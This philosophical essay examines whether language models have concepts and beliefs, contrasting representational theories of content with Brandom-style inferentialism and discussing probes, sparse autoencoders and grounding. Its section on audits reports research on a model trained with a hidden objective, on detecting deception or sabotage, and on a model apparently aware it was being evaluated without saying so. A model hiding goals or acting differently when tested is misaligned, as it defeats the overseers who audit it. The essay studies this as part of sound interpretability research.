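# Representational and inferential criteria for attributing beliefs and concepts to language models

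## What it means to say that a language model has a concept or a belief

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Researchers often describe these models in terms used for human minds, saying, for example, that a model has a concept of cats or believes that someone is testing it. Whether such a description is true depends on how the model works and on what it means to have a concept or a belief, which philosophers disagreed about long before language models existed.

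Two accounts of what it means to have a concept or a belief are most relevant to current research. Under the first, a system has a concept or a belief when something inside it stands for the right thing, roughly as a mark on a map stands for a town. The second requires the system to reason correctly with the concept or belief, drawing the conclusions that follow and giving up claims that new information rules out. The two accounts often agree, but when they don't, one researcher may see strong evidence of belief in an experiment where another sees hardly any.

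### How models work and how researchers look inside them

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so that the numbers for "it" reflect the noun that "it" refers to. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far. In an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the most probable next token after "To be or not to" might be "be". The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The model's computations depend on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections in the network. Developers set these by training the model to predict huge amounts of text, and then adjust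 them using sample conversations and human rankings of its answers.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example of how a researcher might interpret one. Suppose a model had only three neurons, and its average activation on material about cats was [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The line from zero to that point is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new activation, the researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A high score suggests that the text relates to cats. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so one activation can score highly on many directions at once.

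Researchers call a direction or other internal unit a "feature" when they treat it as one meaningful variable of the model. One way to find a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. Training a probe for cats requires examples already labelled as about cats or not. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a few active features from a very large dictionary. Researchers then name the features by looking at the text that activates them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) describes the best-known case, a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted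 them.

Both methods can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by changing an activation or a feature and observing how the output changes. One feature in the 2024 study responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. In other work, cited by Millière and Buckner, erasing information about whether a subject was singular or plural made models worse at choosing the matching verb.

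### From features to concepts, and from concepts to beliefs

Going from "this feature means *cat*" to "the model has the concept of a cat" requires an argument, and going from there to "the model believes that this animal is a cat" requires another.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean a part of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the part of the model the vehicle and what it represents the content. If a cat feature is a part of the model, it is a vehicle, and its content, if it has any, is cats. Finding the vehicle does not by itself establish that it represents cats.

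Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that a kind of conceptual understanding emerges when a model forms features as directions. Chalmers is more cautious about inferring concepts from features, and gives the example of a feature that is active when Claude is being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without having any concept of flattery, and the same may be true of a model. The feature would then mark a trait of the model that researchers find meaningful but the model has no thoughts about.

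Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, the search for a system's concepts, from propositional interpretability, the search for its beliefs, goals and similar states. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as the claim that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. The difference matters to anyone worried about what the model will do, but a list of active features would look much the same in either case.

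Knowing the proposition would still not be enough, because a system can take different attitudes to it. It can believe that a war has started, want a war to start, or suppose that one has started and reason about what would follow. It can also believe a proposition to some degree, which philosophers call a credence. A credence of 0.25 in rain means treating rain as 25% likely. Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for a "thought log" that records attitudes as well as propositions. For a game of chess, the log might list the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 would win, then the goal of making that move. No current method comes close to producing such a log in general.

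Beliefs that a system stores also differ from judgements that it is making now. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, stored beliefs would lie in the weights and active judgements in the activations. A model may therefore have beliefs about cats even if a researcher finds no trace of cats in its activations while it discusses chess.

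Chalmers avoids much of the dispute over whether belief requires a mind, and whether language models have one, by allowing for "generalized" attitudes. These explain behaviour in a similar way to beliefs and goals but do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them in a minimal way, since it registers one temperature and aims at another. This approach seems reasonable, but it leaves the harder problem of saying which proposition a model believes in this generalized sense, and why that one.

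### What gives an internal state its meaning

A theory of content explains what makes a state mean one thing rather than another. Williams and colleagues, for example, ask what makes a representation about cats rather than about dogs or cat-shaped things. A feature that fires on every cat a researcher tests may also fire on a fox or a china ornament. Calling it a cat feature implies that some of those responses are mistakes, but the pattern of firing does not by itself show which ones.

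Researchers can reinterpret a neuron even when the network has not changed, as a recent case from image recognition shows. They had often cited a neuron that responded to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars as an apparent example of a network packing unrelated concepts together. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, proposed in October 2026 that the neuron identifies pointy objects, because it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worried that such descriptions may still be incomplete, since a neuron for pointed objects could, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world.

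Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most theories of content. Information principles tie the content of a state to what causes the state. On this view, neurons that detect edges represent edges because their firing correlates with edges under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the animal's ancestors evolved. Use principles tie content to the state's effects, so a state represents cats roughly when it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Interpretability researchers rely on both kinds of principle, often without naming them, when they use probes to test what information a state carries and interventions to test how the model uses it.

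Neither information nor use seems to be enough alone to determine a state's content. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, which do not trigger a response the way an edge does. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves open which of several contents a state has. Theorists therefore increasingly appeal to both, as Chalmers reports. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise makes content depend on both what produces a state and what the system is set up to do with it.

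Chalmers places inferential theories under use because the conclusions a system draws from a state are among that state's effects. The same category includes theories on which an observer works out a system's beliefs by making sense of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026) take a similar approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They infer a belief from a model's outputs, test how well it predicts those outputs, and conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. "Use" therefore ranges from making a model mention cats more often to guiding a whole course of reasoning.

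### The two criteria and the cat feature

By the representational criterion, we attribute a concept or belief to a system when one of its internal states stands for the right thing and the system uses the state that way. By the inferential criterion, we attribute a concept or belief to a system when it draws, accepts and rejects the right inferences involving that concept or belief. The best-known source of the inferential criterion is the philosopher Robert Brandom. In his view, as *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) puts it, to assert something is to take on a commitment.

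Suppose a model has a feature that fires on text about cats. To apply the representational criterion, a researcher would first test what the feature responds to. It should fire on "kitten", on the French word "chat", and on a description of a cat that never names the animal. It should not fire on text about dogs or on the word "catalogue", which only shares some letters with "cat". The researcher would then intervene on the feature. If amplifying it makes the model bring up cats, and suppressing it makes the model confuse the cat in a story with some other animal, then the model seems to be using the feature to represent cats.

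To apply the inferential criterion, the researcher could ignore the feature and tell the model about a cat named Tibbles. The model should infer that Tibbles is an animal and reject the suggestion that Tibbles is a reptile. If asked how many legs Tibbles has, it may reasonably answer four. If it then learns that Tibbles lost a leg in an accident, it should give up that claim but still hold that Tibbles is a cat and that cats normally have four legs. This last test is the most demanding. A model could repeat "cats are animals" from memory, since the sentence must appear many times in the training text, but to handle the news about Tibbles it has to change one claim and keep the related ones.

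Both criteria involve use, but they differ over how inferences relate to having a concept. A defender of the representational criterion can treat good inferences about Tibbles as evidence that some state inside the model stands for cats. For a defender of the inferential criterion, having the concept consists in being able to make those inferences, and how the model makes them matters much less.

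The two criteria can therefore give different verdicts. Suppose a model's cat feature passes every test of firing and amplification, but the model agrees that cats may be reptiles and says that Tibbles still has four legs. The representational criterion allows that the model has the concept but reasons badly with it. On the inferential criterion, the model has at most a weak grasp of the concept, though it is hard to say how many errors are too many, since people make them too. Now suppose a model reasons perfectly about Tibbles, but nobody can find a cat feature in it. The inferential criterion favours attributing the concept. A defender of the representational criterion would have to keep looking, perhaps for several features that together represent cats. Astral Codex Ten describes a possibility of this kind, in which a model has separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and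 cats as a metaphor.

Attributing a belief requires more than attributing a concept under both criteria. The cat feature would presumably fire on both "Tibbles is a cat" and "Tibbles is not a cat", so it cannot be the belief that Tibbles is a cat. The representational criterion requires a state whose content is the whole proposition, and evidence that the model takes the proposition to be true and is not merely supposing it. Under the inferential criterion, a model should draw consequences from a belief in more contexts than from a supposition. A model that supposes Tibbles is a reptile for the sake of a story may write that Tibbles basks in the sun to keep warm. If it believed that Tibbles was a reptile, it would also recommend a heat lamp when the owner asked for advice outside the story.

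### What audits take for granted

Developers now look inside models before release to find out what the models believe or aim at. Anthropic, for example, trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. Williams and colleagues cite *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for the hope that such methods could detect sabotage or deception before a model goes into use. An audit of this kind depends on the theory of content behind its method, because the method determines what counts as finding a belief.

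In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They report cases from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which this method showed that Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". They acknowledge that they cannot check this directly, since the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable, but they could check whether the measurement varied as it should. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

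That is good evidence that the activations carry information about how test-like a situation is, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. A state could track the typical wording of tests without the model judging that anyone is testing it. An intervention would help, and so would checking whether the model treats being tested as a reason for anything, for instance by concluding that no real customer will read its answer. Astral Codex Ten cites a figure from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which a probe indicated that the model knew it was in a test between 8% and 17% of the time. The same caution applies to this figure, because how much of what the probe detects is knowledge depends on what its direction means.

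On the usual philosophical definition, which Williams and colleagues set out, lying involves stating something that the speaker does not believe. A lie detector that compares a model's statements with its internal states therefore needs a criterion of belief. Suppose a model is writing a story in which Tibbles is a reptile, while a probe indicates that the model represents this as false. An auditor who relied on the mismatch alone would record a lie. But if the auditor then asked the model what to feed Tibbles and got sensible advice about cat food, they would have reason to classify the statement as fiction.

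## Arguments that meaning depends on what an internal state stands for

Suppose a model's cat feature fires on passages about cats but also on passages about foxes at dusk, such as "something slim and pointy-eared slipped along the garden wall in the half-light". The feature could mean *cat* and be wrong about the fox, or it could mean *cat or fox at dusk* and never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty of choosing between such interpretations the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second.

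Beliefs can be false, so a theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state's content is false of the case at hand. If a state's content included everything that ever set the state off, the state would be true whenever it occurred. The main theories tie content to information, causes, functions or structure, and they disagree about which cases count as misrepresentation.

### Information

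Fred Dretske started from the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that *p* if the probability of *p* given the state is 1, provided that certain background conditions hold. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) sets out this definition alongside its rivals. Suppose a model's cat feature fires only when a passage is about a cat or a fox at dusk. When it fires, the probability of a cat is below 1, but the probability of a cat or a fox at dusk is 1. Applied directly, the definition favours the disjunctive content "cat or fox at dusk" over "cat".

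Dretske avoided this result by holding that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period. If a feature had fired only on cats by then and later fired on a fox at dusk, it would misrepresent the fox. For a language model, the learning period is presumably training. But training text covers so much that it probably included foxes at dusk, and if the feature was still firing on them when training ended, its content is disjunctive again.

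Other theorists ask only that the state make *p* more probable. That lets in too much, since a cat feature also makes it more probable that a passage mentions a vet or a sofa. A more precise option is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses in his own account. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; F) = H(Z) − H(Z | F)

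Here Z is the property, F is whether the feature fires, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose that out of 1,000 passages, 100 are about cats, 10 are about foxes at dusk, and the feature fires on exactly those 110. It then carries roughly 0.42 bits of information on whether a passage is about a cat, and roughly 0.50 bits on whether it is about a cat or a fox at dusk. A rule that chose the content about which the feature carries the most information would again choose the disjunction.

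### Causes

Fodor's own solution is that a concept means *zebra* if zebras reliably cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because zebras do. Mules painted to look like zebras can also cause the concept, but only because zebras cause it. Fodor called this dependence asymmetric because the link between zebras and the concept doesn't depend on the mules.

By the same reasoning, the cat feature would mean *cat*, and its response to a fox would be a mistake. Descriptions of foxes at dusk activate the feature because they resemble descriptions of cats. If descriptions of cats stopped activating it, descriptions of foxes would presumably stop too, but a model could learn to tell foxes apart and the feature would still respond to cats.

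This direction of dependence is hard to establish. Cats and foxes may both activate the feature because it responds to small animals with pointed ears. In that case neither link depends on the other, and *small pointy-eared animal* is the better label. Similarly, the neuron that researchers had linked to foxes and cars may respond to pointed objects in general. One could test the explanation for cats and foxes by training a second model on text that never mentions cats and checking whether a similar feature still fires on foxes. However, one would still have to decide which feature in the second model corresponded to the original one.

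### Functions, and what training has to do with them

Function-based (teleosemantic) theories allow for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because that is what hearts evolved to do. In Ruth Millikan's classic version, evolution determines a state's function, and the state represents what it has the function of indicating or of enabling the system to respond to. Suppose mice have a brain state that is triggered by cats and makes the mice run. If the state evolved because it saved mice from cats, then a mouse that runs from a cat-shaped bush has misrepresented the bush as a cat.

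But foxes also eat mice, so a mouse that runs from a fox at dusk is doing what its ancestors needed to do, and the state might mean *predator*. The best-known example of this problem is the toad, which snaps at small, dark, moving objects because these are often flies. Karen Neander holds that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects, since its function is to respond to them. Millikan puts more weight on the processes that use the state, which suggests that it represents food. A toad that snaps at a drifting pellet has made a mistake if the state means *food* but not if it means *small, dark, moving object*.

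In a language model, training takes the place of evolution. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction error, so weights that help prediction tend to persist. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that these changes are directed while biological mutations are random, but they see no reason for the difference to matter, because both processes provide a standard for whether the result works well or badly.

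This gives a promising account of the fox example. Suppose the cat feature survived training because it made words such as "purred" and "litter tray" more probable where they actually occurred. When it fires on the fox and makes "purred" more probable, it performs poorly at the function that explains its survival, so it has misrepresented the fox as a cat. The answer would change if, in most of the training passages about foxes at dusk, a character mistook the fox for a cat. Firing would then have helped the model predict what the character said next, and the feature's function might be to track what people in the text take to be cats.

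Models also go through more than one stage of training, and Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that these stages have different objectives. A feature may have acquired one function when the model learned to predict text and another when developers trained it to be a helpful assistant. Harding adds that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, can give a state a function.

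The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman example shows a strange consequence of tying content to history. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy behaves like the original, and would even ask for a glass of water in the same words, but it has no evolutionary past, so on the classic theory its states represent nothing.

Nicholas Shea accepts part of this consequence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports his view that Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Learning and design, like evolution, can create functions. Shea's central notion is the task function, something a system does robustly because selection or learning has stabilised it. This version suits language models much better than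 the classic one, since they have a history of learning but no biological ancestors. It still makes content depend on the past, though. If a developer filled a network with random weights and by chance got an exact copy of a trained model, the two networks would behave identically, but at first only the trained one would represent anything. On this view, saying what a model's features mean requires knowing how it was trained as well as what is inside it.

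### Structural resemblance

A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks mirror the distances between places. According to structural theories, internal states represent things in the same way, when the relations among the states match those among the things. A cat feature would mean *cat* because of its position relative to the model's other features, perhaps close to those for kittens and dogs and far from the one for bridges. If a fox activated the cat feature, the model would be misrepresenting the fox as a cat.

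A 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick suggests that language models have structure of this kind. They gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. Given examples that used only some of the directions, such as north and east, GPT-3 could answer questions about the others. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual words no longer fitted, provided it was given examples of the new arrangement. Similarly, given examples matching shades of red to their numerical codes, the model could predict the codes for shades of blue.

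Goldstein and Levinstein cite these results in favour of structural representation, but acknowledge that structure alone may not determine content, because several sets of things can stand in the same relations. The rotated grids illustrate this difficulty, since GPT-3 could attach the same set of relations to more than one layout. The examples in the experiment determined which way was north, which the relations alone could not do.

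According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models are converging on the structure of reality as they improve. Its proponents found that better models agree more on which inputs are similar to which, even when some models process images and others text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that this agreement does not show what any state represents, or how a model's correct responses differ from its errors. It also cites later work in which much of the agreement disappeared once researchers corrected for chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

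### Harding's three conditions

No theory of representation is generally accepted, so Harding takes conditions that many theories share and asks how a researcher would test for each in a language model. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary or sufficient.

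To test whether activations carry information about a property Z, a researcher trains a probe to predict Z from some of the activations and tests it on others, because the probe could have memorised its training examples. If the probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is L bits, then the activations carry at least H(Z) − L bits of information about Z, where H(Z) is the entropy of Z.

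The test for use is an intervention that Harding calls "ablate". The researcher changes an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, and checks that the model does worse at its task. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activation, so Harding requires the change to work on every probe that could plausibly stand in for them. If *h* is the activation, *a*(*h*) the altered version and *g* any such probe, the requirement is:

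H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*))

After a researcher removes information about one property, probes for other properties should give roughly the same answers as before. Otherwise, the damage might come from something else. The model should also get worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the researcher removes information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence that the model had been using that information, even if it made the prediction worse.

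Testing for misrepresentation requires a case that the model gets wrong. Harding imagines BERT judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, it had been misrepresenting the word.

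The third test helps with the fox example. Suppose a model reads about the animal on the wall and predicts that it will purr. If a researcher edits the activation to indicate a fox and the model's predictions improve, then the later layers had been using the original activation to represent a cat. This favours *cat* over *cat or fox at dusk* as the state's meaning, because a state with the second meaning should have led to predictions that allowed for both animals. However, the result depends on the task. The same edit would make the predictions worse if the passage continued with a short-sighted neighbour calling "Here, puss".

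Yetman agrees with Harding about information and largely about use, but he leaves out her third condition, misrepresentation. Harding includes it because she wants correct representation to help explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman replies that a system can fail with an accurate representation, as when someone holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down and reliably gets lost, and can succeed at a narrow task with a mostly inaccurate one. He is right that success alone cannot show that a representation is accurate. But his conditions are meant to show whether a system has representations at all, and he leaves open what they represent and whether any of them are beliefs. To attribute a belief, a researcher has to be able to say when it would be false, so something like Harding's third condition is still necessary.

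Harding acknowledges that all of these tests are idealised. A researcher can train only a sample of the plausible probes and check only some of the other properties that an edit might disturb.

### Whether language models satisfy the theories

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do well by the standards of all the main theories of representation. They draw five conditions from these theories and find evidence that the models meet each one. The conditions are that internal states carry information, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

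Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the board or telling it the rules. Probes could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. That satisfies the information condition, but the model might have stored only the moves, and the probe might have computed the board from them. The researchers therefore edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. For reasoning, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which GPT-4 judged whether improvised objects counted as mops or pencils. Like people, it gave more weight to an object's physical form and how someone used it than to why someone had made it. The colour and direction experiments provide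 the evidence on structure, and training is the selection process.

They also report contrary results. Othello-GPT may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, and models that have learned "A is B" sometimes fail to infer "B is A". They accept that the conditions can be met to different degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them a little, but conclude that the case for language models is much stronger, which seems right.

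The argument does more to show that models represent something than to show what they represent. Much of the evidence comes from different models and different states: Othello-GPT's internal states for board squares pass the tests for information and causal effect, while the best evidence of structure concerns colours and directions in GPT-3. To support a claim such as "this feature means *cat*", the same feature should pass several of the tests, with the same content each time. Othello is also an unusually easy case because the moves fully determine the board, so researchers can check the probe against a definite answer. They have no comparable check for most of what a language model reads about.

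Goldstein and Levinstein treat belief as a further question beyond representation, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. On a standard account, believing that it is raining is roughly being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were raining. For example, someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry would tend to take an umbrella. A system could therefore represent rain without believing anything about it, if the representation didn't guide the system's actions in this way.

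What it takes to have beliefs and desires depends on the theory. For interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson, a system has them if attributing them best explains its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske look for an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein see promising evidence of beliefs and desires in agents that plan and carry out long programming tasks, since it is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains a bug and wants to fix it. The evidence against this is that users supply the agent's goals, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change its behaviour.

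They regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to attributing beliefs, and sketch two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to achieve it while its beliefs stay the same. The second reply is hard to assess without a way to find out what the model believes apart from what it says. This is one reason they think representationalists have an easier task than interpretationists, since researchers can examine a model's internal states in full. They still find the evidence on belief inconclusive.

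### From words to things

None of this helps if a language model's states are only about text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so it is hard to see how the learner could find out which of them refers to horses. Harnad concluded that a computer that manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

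Language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, which unlike dictionary entries reflect how people use words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that vectors still face the same difficulty. They distinguish several kinds of grounding, such as links to the senses and links to other words, and hold that the relevant kind is reference, a connection between an internal state and something in the world. A vector for "horse" could be in exactly the right place relative to those for "pony" and "saddle" and still lack that connection.

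One reply is that a model's internal states are causally connected to the world, but indirectly. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a state can represent something that does not cause it. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading, because a drop in air pressure causes both. They also suggest that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what produced the text it reads, as scientists do about things too small to see.

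However, a causal chain is easy to find and passes through many things besides cats, including writers, keyboards and the word "cat" itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add the condition that a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and acquired the function of doing so through a history of selection. They think some language models meet this condition, particularly those trained on human ratings of their answers. As Harding explains the idea, such training can give a model tasks that involve the world as well as the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, since training on images does not by itself give a model's states the right function.

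This reply is much better than an appeal to long causal chains, but its strength depends on how a model is trained. When a model learns only to predict text, its error is measured the same way whether the text is true or false, so tracking cats accurately helps only where it improves predictions of what people write about cats. Human ratings improve on this to the extent that people check the answers. A rater who believes that cats can safely drink milk will reward a model for agreeing. Training on results that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs, gives a model's states a firmer link to something beyond text. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since they first circulated their argument, models increasingly handle images as well as text and work within systems that use tools. Both changes give developers more opportunities for such training.

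Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the possibility that models might be just as successful without reference, in which case their success would not be evidence of reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) attributes any grounding that models have to the traces people leave in language when they refer to things, which training turns into stable numerical relations. Other philosophers look for meaning in the role that a state plays among other states.

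Even a complete solution would not settle which of several possible contents a feature has. Harding points out that knowing that models can represent the world does not tell us which properties of it they represent. The cat feature might stand for cats, for pets that purr, or for whatever English-speaking writers call a cat. If two of these properties always occur together in the training text, and no intervention on the model can separate them, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the feature represents. This may be harmless for cats, but it would matter a great deal for a feature that auditors interpret as the model's belief that someone is testing it.

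### The theory behind feature labels

Interpretability researchers usually label a feature by the inputs that activate it. This practice assumes an informational theory of content, in which a feature means whatever its activity indicates about the input. Probing relies on the same theory. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a model's activations and a property.

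Researchers rarely apply the theory fully, though. In the example of the 1,000 passages, it would require them to label the feature "cat or fox at dusk", which carries more information. A researcher who writes "cat" and treats the ten foxes as errors may well be right, but needs a further reason, such as evidence that training preserved the feature because it helped the model predict text about cats.

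Amplifying the feature would not be enough to justify the shorter label. The model would probably start to mention cats, but it might do so whichever label is right, since ten of every eleven passages that activate the feature are about cats. It would be more useful to give the model the passage about the animal on the wall, without amplifying the feature, and see whether it goes on to write about a cat.

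## Arguments that meaning depends on what follows from what

A feature that fired on all and only passages about cats would meet the information condition perfectly, but philosophers who explain meaning by inference would still ask what the model could conclude from it. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, imagines a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Someone could use it to learn that cats and doorknobs are grivey while dogs and window shades are not, and could go on to label things as grivey without ever making a mistake. But that person would have no idea what they had found out about cats, because nothing follows from being grivey.

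Brandom draws on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things labels them reliably but lacks the concept of red, because it does not know that red things are coloured or that they cannot be wholly green.

Understanding a word therefore involves knowing both when to apply it and what follows from applying it. Claims that can be made in the same circumstances can have different consequences. For example, Brandom could assert "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" in the same circumstances, but only the first implies that lightning will not strike him before he starts. Researchers who label a feature by the text that activates it consider only the circumstances of application.

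### Starting from inference

Philosophers have usually explained inference in terms of representation. On this view, words stand for things, a sentence is true if things are as it describes them, and an inference is good if true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. Sellars and Brandom instead start from the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and try to explain representation in terms of the inferences people make.

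If meaning depends on what follows from what, truth and reference need a new explanation. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) describes Brandom's account, in which calling a claim true means endorsing it. Reference depends partly on which substitutions people accept. People who treat "the morning star" and "the evening star" as names for one thing will infer "The evening star is a planet" from "The morning star is a planet", and vice versa. Replacing "is a cat" with "is an animal" gives a good inference, but the reverse replacement does not, which is a sign that these phrases are predicates and not names.

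The most important inferences in this account are material inferences, which are good because of what their non-logical words mean. "California is west of New York" supports "New York is east of California" because of the meanings of "west" and "east"; formal logic alone does not connect the two sentences. Two claims are incompatible if accepting one rules out accepting the other. A sentence's inferential role consists of what supports it, what it supports and what it is incompatible with, both alone and in combination with other sentences. A word's role is what it contributes to the roles of the sentences that contain it.

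People confidently infer "Tibbles has four legs" from "Tibbles is a cat", and withdraw the conclusion when they learn of an exception. A traditional logician would say that this material inference is a logical one with a missing premise, that all cats have four legs. But that premise is false, because some cats have lost a leg. The logician could restrict it to cats that have not lost a leg, then to those that were also born with four, and so on, but it is hard to see where the list would end, and people make the inference without any such list.

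Scientific terms provide another argument for starting from inference. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, observes that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems, because the terms have no definitions in simpler words. Inferential roles also distinguish words that stand for the same thing. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, someone who knows both terms could accept that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does. The two terms have the same reference, so something else must explain the difference, and their roles in that person's reasoning are an obvious candidate.

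### Patterns of reasoning and rules of reasoning

An inferential role can be either a pattern in how a system reasons or a set of rules for how it should reason. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block take the first, descriptive approach. In Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, the role of a symbol is its causal role in reasoning and deliberation. Block's example is an internal sentence that links "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". It means "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal" if it has effects such as these:

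- Together with "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- Together with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to block "Felix is a cat" and produce "Felix is not a cat".
- Together with the question whether Felix is an animal, it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

The role also includes what the system would do in circumstances that never arise. For example, it includes how the system would respond to being told that Felix is not an animal, even if nobody ever tells it so.

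Block assumes that thinking uses sentence-like internal symbols, which researchers have not established for language models. But he explains how ordinary words can have the same role as internal symbols. A computer may accept "3 + 4", convert the numbers to binary, add them and convert the answer back to "7". If we ignore the conversions, the decimal digits have the same role as the binary ones. Similarly, if a model reliably converts between text and some internal code, a researcher can study the roles of its internal states by giving it sentences and seeing what it concludes.

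Brandom takes the normative approach, which treats inferential roles as rules that a speaker is answerable to. Someone who calls Tibbles a cat is committed to Tibbles being an animal, whether or not they ever draw that conclusion. This approach is attractive because it allows for mistakes. Saul Kripke asked what distinguishes a person who wrongly answers 5 to "57 + 65" from one who uses "+" for a strange function that gives 5 for those numbers. If meaning is just a pattern of answers, nothing distinguishes two people whose patterns are the same. On a normative account, the first person has broken the rule for "+", while the second has followed a different rule.

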